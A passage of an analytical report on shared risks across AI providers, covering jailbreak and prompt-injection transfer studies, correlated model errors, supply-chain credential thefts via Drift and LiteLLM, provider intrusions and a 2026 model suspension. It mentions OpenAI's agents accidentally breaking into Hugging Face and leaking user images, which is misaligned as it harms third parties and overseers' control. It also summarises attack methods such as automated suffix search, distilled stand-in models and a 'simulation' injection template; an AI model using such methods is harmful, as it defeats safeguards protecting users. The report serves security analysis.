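| The software and instructions around the model | The same openings for prompt injection | Not if the customer keeps the same software |

The term "teacher" in the second row comes from distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Developers use distillation to give the student some of the teacher's abilities, but the student may also acquire the teacher's weaknesses. Two students of the same teacher can therefore share weaknesses even if they have different names and owners.

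Ghanem's table is an argument about causes and does not measure how much each one matters. Experiments with jailbreaks give a better idea.

### Jailbreaks that transferred in 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a jailbreak developed on open-weight models could also work on leading commercial ones. People had devised most earlier jailbreaks by hand, but Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find a string of characters that could be added to a forbidden request. The search repeatedly changed parts of the string and kept the changes that made a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It needed the model's parameters to identify promising changes. The researchers ran it on several requests and several models at once so that the string would not depend on the peculiarities of any one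 of them.

These strings succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. An OpenAI customer would therefore have gained little protection against this attack by also using PaLM-2, but a great deal by also using Claude.

Vicuna, one of the open-weight models in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the high success rate on OpenAI's models, since an attack on Vicuna may have been partly an attack on ChatGPT. It does not obviously explain the result for PaLM-2.

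Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that transfer depended on how strongly a jailbreak worked on the first model and how similarly the two models represented text internally. When they trained the first model on the second one's answers to harmless questions, a form of distillation, more jailbreaks transferred. An attacker who cannot see a commercial model's parameters could therefore train a stand-in on its ordinary answers and look for weaknesses in it. Refusing harmful requests would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only harmless answers for the training.

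### The number of attacks needed to break a group

A transfer rate describes what happens when somebody tries an attack on one more model. It does not show how many attacks somebody would need to break a whole group. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this:

systemic adversarial robustness = fewest distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models ÷ number of models

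A low score means that a few attacks are enough. With six models, the score could work out as follows:

| Attacks that exist | Score for breaking all six | Score for breaking half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input breaks all six models | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| One input breaks models 1 to 3, another breaks models 4 to 6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Every model needs its own input | 6/6, or 1 | 3/6 |

An attacker can break every model in all three cases, so testing the models one by one would show no difference between the groups. But the attacker has to find six inputs in the last case and only one in the first.

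Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They found that fooling a group of 20 programs took more distinct attacks when the programs varied more in design and training. When they trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single teacher, the number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, although each program alone was about as easy to fool as before.

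The researchers then tested two pools of language models. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models. They trained both pools on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they took 100 harmful requests and searched for strings to add to them that would make the models comply.

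| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Eight-model pool | Six-model pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the training | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs | 3.82 | 1.73 |

The score for breaking the whole pool fell from 0.68 to 0.48 for the eight models and from 0.54 to 0.29 for the six. Breaking half of the eight models took only about two attacks at first, and 1.4 by the end.

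These numbers are upper bounds. The researchers searched for a string that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. A better search might have found strings that broke more models at once. Even with the best string at each step, this method could use up to about three times as many strings as necessary on eight models. The real pools may therefore be easier to break than the table suggests, and the small drop from 3.26 to 3.07 deserves little weight.

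The setting also favoured the attacker. All the models were open, and the search had access to each model's probability of producing a given answer. The pools did not include the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, which an outsider would have to attack with much less information.

It is also uncertain whether the models became easier to break because they became more alike. Some answered harmful requests without any attack, and the original models in the six-model pool had received no safety training. If further training simply makes models more willing to answer, fewer attacks are needed to break them even if their weaknesses are no more similar. A separate test on ten small models suggests that this is only part of the explanation. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the score for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while their average individual robustness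 fell by 5.3%. But Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the models with their earlier versions, not with models that had each learned from a different teacher, so the results do not fully separate the effect of a common teacher from that of extra training.

### The prompt injection competition

The best evidence on the leading commercial models comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, putting their injections in emails, files and web pages. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing this to the user. The success rate ranged from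 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models:

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | How often they worked elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
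| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks transferred mainly from well-defended models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues think that an injection must exploit something general about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model. An attack did not always work a second time, even on the Claude or GPT model it had originally succeeded against. It worked again in at least half of cases, so rates of 44% to 81% on competitors' models are high.

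One participant used a template to tell the agent that its task was taking place inside a simulation. With only small changes of wording, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In Herley's terms, this attack is scalable even when the victims use different providers.

The row for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an injection that had worked on one model for use against another, which may have made transfer look more common. They saw the whole conversation before they wrote the injection, an advantage real attackers seldom have. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can be much better at resisting attacks. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added afterwards, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

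### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models from different companies also often make the same ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Even unrelated models would probably match a little more often than that, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

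Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from different companies may therefore still be similar. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

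Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, and the mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models. Their measure of similarity counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

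Errors shared across models are a problem for a business that uses one provider's model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it approves wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks could miss a security flaw for the same reason, although a wrong answer in a test is not itself a security flaw.

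### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if different teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

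Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

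The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper rejected the assumption of independence only for this one program, and said N-version programming might still be useful.

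Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two such programs each fail on 10% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs fail on the same 1%. Now suppose that half of the inputs never cause failures, and that each program fails on 20% of the other half. Each program still fails on 10% of all inputs, but they now fail together on 2%, twice as many. Ghanem argues that shared training makes this worse for AI models, because it can make the same inputs hard for all of them.

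In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the same kind of entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

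That is 3.7 times the expected number, while the students' programs had about ten times the expected number. A single bad program with 10,469 failures greatly raised the expected number for the AI programs, so the lower ratio doesn't show that they are more independent. Among the Rust programs, Ron and colleagues expected about five joint failures and found 419. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents made this mistake, in all three languages and with tools from several companies.

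Voting still helped, since it can overrule one unusually bad program. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members made the same mistake, which a vote can't correct.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Using several models helped, but changing their instructions made almost no difference.

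Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and Goel, but the studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Whether models will become more alike as they improve probably depends on the task.

### The value of a second provider against attack

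Tests with random inputs overstate how much protection a second provider adds against attackers. If two models both fail on one input in a million, they will seldom fail together by accident, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Shared failures also seem to be most common where attackers are likely to look, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together more often on extreme inputs.

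How much a second provider helps also depends on what the business does with it. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 injections work on provider A's model and 50 work on provider B's:

| Arrangement | Injections that work if the flaws are independent | Injections that work if 60% of those that beat A also beat B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The business uses only A | 20 | 20 |
| It gives some tasks to A and others to B | 69 | 58 |
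| Both models must approve every action | 1 | 12 |

Dividing the work between the models limits the damage from injections that beat only one of them, but it gives the attacker more injections that work somewhere in the business. Requiring both models to approve is safer. If their flaws were independent, this would stop 19 of the 20 injections that beat A, but when 60% of those injections also beat the other model, it stops only eight.

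The 60% is invented, but it lies within the range that the competition found for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, a second model would have stopped 19% to 56% of the injections that worked on Opus. Opus would have stopped nearly all of the injections that worked on Qwen3 VL, but a business could get that benefit by using Opus alone. Choosing a well-defended model therefore seems to matter more than having two. The competition did not test pairs of models. An attacker who knew that a business used two would look for an injection that worked on both, much as Zou and colleagues searched on several models at once.

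A different kind of check may add more protection than another model. Ghanem points out that fixed rules in ordinary software, such as a payment limit, do not share a model's blind spots for the faults those rules cover.

A second provider helps more with risks that come from the company than with risks that come from its model. Users can switch to it when the first has an outage, and a thief who steals one provider's customer records does not get the other's, unless a common cause affects both providers.

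## Thefts through shared AI suppliers: Drift in 2025 and LiteLLM in 2026

A supplier that connects many businesses to other services can be a common cause of this kind, because it often holds keys to all of them. Thieves exploited this at Drift, an AI chat product, in August 2025, and at LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models, in March and October 2026. They wanted credentials, meaning passwords, access keys and anything else that proves to a computer who is making a request. They did not have to fool an AI model in any of these cases.

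### Access tokens

When a business connects a product like Drift to another service, an employee signs in to that service once, usually with a password and a code from a phone, and approves the connection. The service then issues an access token, which the product stores and sends with every later request. The service accepts the token as evidence of that login and does not ask for the password or the code again.

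With this arrangement, the employee never gives Drift a password, and the business can limit what a token permits or cancel the token without changing anything else. But an ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. Strong passwords and phone codes don't stop a thief who has a token, because the thief doesn't need to log in.

Tokens that expire quickly give only partial protection, because a thief may also steal the refresh token, which a product usually stores and exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Okta, which sells login systems, therefore recommends short-lived tokens tied to the computer or program that received them, so that a copy does not work elsewhere.

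A supplier with 700 customers stores at least 700 tokens. An intruder who gains access to them does not have to defeat 700 separate login systems, so the attack is scalable in Herley's sense.

### Drift, August 2025

Companies put Drift's chat agent on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and connect it to the customer records that many of them keep with Salesforce. The sales software company Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the theft back to Salesloft's account on GitHub, according to The Record. The later steps come from Google's own report, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*:

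1. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to the GitHub account, downloaded material from it, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's area of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
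4. On 9 August, the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted to find more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesforce records include support cases, and people sometimes paste a password into a request for help. A stolen record could therefore give access to a system that had never been connected to Drift.

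On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which protected every customer at once. The thieves still had the data they had exported, so each customer had to find and change any passwords in it.

The first assurances were also wrong. Salesloft indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google repeated this on 26 August. Two days later, Google reported the email thefts and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. According to SecurityWeek, Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September but kept Drift disconnected.

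The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of over 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The real number is probably higher, since companies do not always announce such losses. SQ Magazine names Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Google among the confirmed victims, although Google said that it had never been a Drift customer and that nobody had compromised its own systems.

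In September, Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, according to CyberScoop.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives programmers one way to send requests to more than 100 AI models, so a program can switch models with little rewriting. It needs the customer's access key for each provider. Researchers at the security company Sonatype said that attackers who compromise LiteLLM can therefore collect secrets without breaking into the providers themselves, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

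The thieves, a criminal group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. In late February an intruder stole a Trivy credential. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, so the intruder may have used one that still worked to read the replacements. On 19 March TeamPCP published malicious versions of Trivy.

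LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes each new version, automatically installed the newest version of the scanner Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), lists this as one of three causes. The others were that all the steps ran in one shared environment and that this environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read those credentials.

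On 24 March the thieves uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the Python package registry. The malware searched infected machines for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. The malware in the second version ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The research company FutureSearch noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until one of the company's machines crashed. Nobody there had chosen to install that version of LiteLLM, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A plug-in for the coding assistant Cursor had installed it as one of its components.

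The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

FutureSearch's figures work out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780, so they seem to disagree mostly about when PyPI blocked the files. PyPI runs the registry and should know best, but FutureSearch took its download counts from PyPI's public records. Neither number is a count of victims, partly because the first version's malware ran only if a program used LiteLLM's proxy, a component that handles requests for many users.

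Whether a business was exposed depended largely on how it handled updates. A programmer can pin a package, which means naming the exact version to install, or accept any recent version. Accepting recent versions automatically let the malware in, although automatic updates had protected Windows users from slow patching. FutureSearch found that 2,337 other packages on PyPI used LiteLLM, and that 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Users of LiteLLM's own online service and its official ready-to-run copies were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the versions in both.

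### Victims of the March thefts

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, confirmed that it was one of the victims. It is also a shared supplier, recruiting doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Unconfirmed reports said the thieves had taken customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

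In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, but said this was a reconstruction that needed independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK based the estimate on files that the thieves had collected, and a company's name in such a file does not prove that anybody used its credentials.

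The name "LiteLLM attack" is also misleading for most of these organisations. The security company SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 95% of the organisations appeared in them before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed (*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Those thefts must have come through Trivy or another earlier stage of the campaign. Only about 100 organisations first appeared on 24 March, though the records are incomplete and LiteLLM may have exposed many more. The thieves had OpenAI access keys from 157 organisations and Amazon keys from 321. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI, but that software holding so many keys was valuable to compromise along the way.

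After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Mandiant to investigate and paused new releases until 30 March. It also began using PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which accepts uploads only from a project's approved release process and replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. FutureSearch wrote that this system would have prevented the attack.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

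Seven months later, an intruder took over LiteLLM's approved release process. According to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the chain began on 27 May, when an employee mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key.

The intruder used it on 10 October. The agents had been using an unrestricted GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats this type of token as having already passed the second login step, even for sensitive changes. The intruder could use the token to control all of the company's code, and soon had the tokens of two engineers as well.

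A new release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish urgent fixes. The intruder used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it. An owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so the change probably made the attack harder to notice but wasn't necessary for it.

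The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes on 21 October, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The ready-to-run copies, which had been safe in March, were also malicious and stayed up for more than two and a half hours, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Business customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were safe.

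About four and a half hours after the upload, someone was already testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could run, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Criminals use such logins to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign, but nobody has identified the October intruder.

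Both LiteLLM compromises began with a leak that a company had already discovered. Aqua Security did not fully replace its credentials, and LiteLLM failed to replace one key. Copies of a leaked key still work after it is deleted from a public page, and only cancelling the key stops them from working.

### A new dependency in place of the old one

Businesses often adopt LiteLLM to avoid depending on one AI provider, but they then all depend on LiteLLM. FutureSearch, for example, used it to choose among many providers' models by quality, speed and cost.

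| Event | Business that uses one provider directly | Business that uses three providers through LiteLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A provider's service stops | Its AI work stops | It can switch to another provider |
| A thief copies one provider's customer keys | It loses its only key | It loses one of three keys |
| Thieves publish a malicious LiteLLM version | Nothing happens, unless another package installs LiteLLM | It may lose all three keys and everything else the malware finds |

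The first row shows a real benefit, and a business that uses three providers would need software to switch between them even without LiteLLM. If the business wrote its own, its software might have more bugs, but a thief would have to attack that business separately.

A business can keep most of the benefit by waiting before it installs new versions, and PyPI suggests three days. All the malicious LiteLLM versions were removed from PyPI within about two and a half hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception. If every user waited, no early users like FutureSearch would notice a crash, and discovering malicious versions would depend on security researchers who scan new packages.

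### Data held by OpenAI and Anthropic

Attackers used Drift and LiteLLM to reach data stored elsewhere. The large AI providers store users' conversations themselves, and the best-known early exposure of those conversations was not a theft.

In March 2023 ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have shown some the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, a free library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the requested data could stay in a shared connection and go to the next person whose request used it. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the fault. It later found that the fault might also have shown other users the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

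In November 2025 an intruder stole data from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. OpenAI said the data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or access keys. A criminal could use these details to write a convincing message pretending to be from OpenAI. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

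In two intrusions in 2026, researchers got further into a provider's own systems. Both times, they were working under programmes that reward people for reporting flaws.

On 25 July the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI through Discourse, the outside software behind its discussion forum. The forum used an outdated program for processing images, which let the researchers take control of its server. A flaw in OpenAI's shared login system then let them pose as an employee. That employee's ChatGPT account was connected to GitHub, which gave them access to OpenAI's private code. They proposed a harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the program that exploited the image flaw, after the older Opus 4.8 failed.

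In October another start-up, Cathedral, used AI agents to reach Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral saw internal messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and business proposals. Anthropic said that it closed the access the same day and that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but not users' conversations with Claude, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

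The intrusion at Anthropic exposed more business information, but the one at OpenAI was probably more dangerous. A criminal in Hacktron's position might have tried to change the code behind ChatGPT, though someone normally has to approve a proposed change.

OpenAI's own agents also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, the company said on 25 September, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). It would not say when the leak happened or whether the images showed real people. Two months earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had accidentally broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It was still working out everything the agents had done.

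### Confirmed losses and the feared loss

The great fear about a provider is that a thief could copy all its users' conversations. The confirmed losses in these incidents are far smaller:

| Incident | What outsiders saw or took | Users' conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT fault, March 2023 | Some users' payment details | Titles, and possibly some first messages |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | API customers' names, email addresses and locations | None, according to OpenAI |
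| OpenAI intrusion, July 2026 | Employees' accounts and access to private code | None reported, apart from access to employees' own accounts |
| OpenAI's agents, disclosed September 2026 | 53 users' images | None reported |
| Anthropic intrusion, October 2026 | Internal business information | None, according to Anthropic |

Thefts from suppliers have done more confirmed damage to businesses than any of these. This may be because suppliers are easier to steal from, or because there are many more of them.

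The small losses so far are weak evidence that a large one is unlikely. If a provider had a 10% chance each year of losing all its conversations, it would still have a 66% chance of avoiding such a loss for four years. The intrusions by Hacktron and Cathedral also ended where the researchers chose to stop or Anthropic shut them out, while a thief would have had a strong reason to continue. A provider can limit the possible loss by storing less, including by deleting past conversations.

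## Two interruptions of service in 2026

Customers can also lose access to an AI service while their data stays safe. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults during the same few hours. Nobody has reported that an attacker caused either interruption.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

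On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos above every other model, and above all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

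Three days after the release, one reported weakness in Fable ended access to both models worldwide:

1. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.
2. The US government learned of their report. On 12 June it issued an export control directive, an order restricting what a company may supply to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.
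3. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.
4. Businesses that had built Fable into their own products lost it too, as did customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could switch off a model for everyone much more easily than for foreigners alone, so Americans lost access as well. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so customers had no time to prepare.

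Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which may include everyone who could have used it through other companies' products. The damage was probably smaller than you would expect from that number. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

### The dispute over the order

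The government feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The fear had a reasonable basis, since Fable had all of Mythos's ability to attack software and only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

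Anthropic objected that the reported technique had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also wrote that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. If so, foreigners cut off by the order could still get the same abilities from several other models.

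Anthropic also argued that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a law with a fair and open procedure. The letter it received contained no details of the security concern.

Anthropic and officials disagreed largely about which risk mattered. Anthropic was judging what the reported technique did, while officials seem to have worried about what a better one might do. A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a broad one is near, especially as testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a broad one and found none. But a government that waits for proof may act too late. Central operation also had an advantage here, because the government could have Fable withdrawn, while it could not have recalled an open-weight model.

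On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had made several changes and promises by then:

- It trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable's users get a notice when the filter blocks a request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.
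- It will give government testers early access to models that are significantly more capable in areas that matter to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about important jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, and the alarmed officials would have had a common standard to consult.

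Anthropic said that the new filter would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A business that had tested Fable in June therefore got back a somewhat different product in July.

### One government over several providers

During the suspension, a business could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing provider. A second provider would have been more useful if the order had covered Anthropic's whole range. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer in Europe or Asia that relies on two American providers could lose access to both, because the same government can restrict them. A provider in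 another country, or an open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded, gives more protection.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular advanced model. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were especially exposed, because they might have moved to Fable without deciding to and then lost it three days later.

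The episode also suggests that someone could interrupt a rival's service without attacking its machines, by sending officials an alarming report about its model to get it withdrawn. There is no sign that Amazon's researchers intended this, and they worked with Anthropic on the repair. But a misleading report could achieve more when officials take fewer steps between receiving a report and issuing an order.

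### The outages of 3 September

On the morning of 3 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the part of SpaceX that makes the chatbot Grok, all reported faults. The times below are Pacific time and come mainly from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026):

| Service | Start | End | The company's explanation |
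| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | About 6:25 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | A "routing error", which OpenAI fixed at about 8:17, followed by another period of errors |

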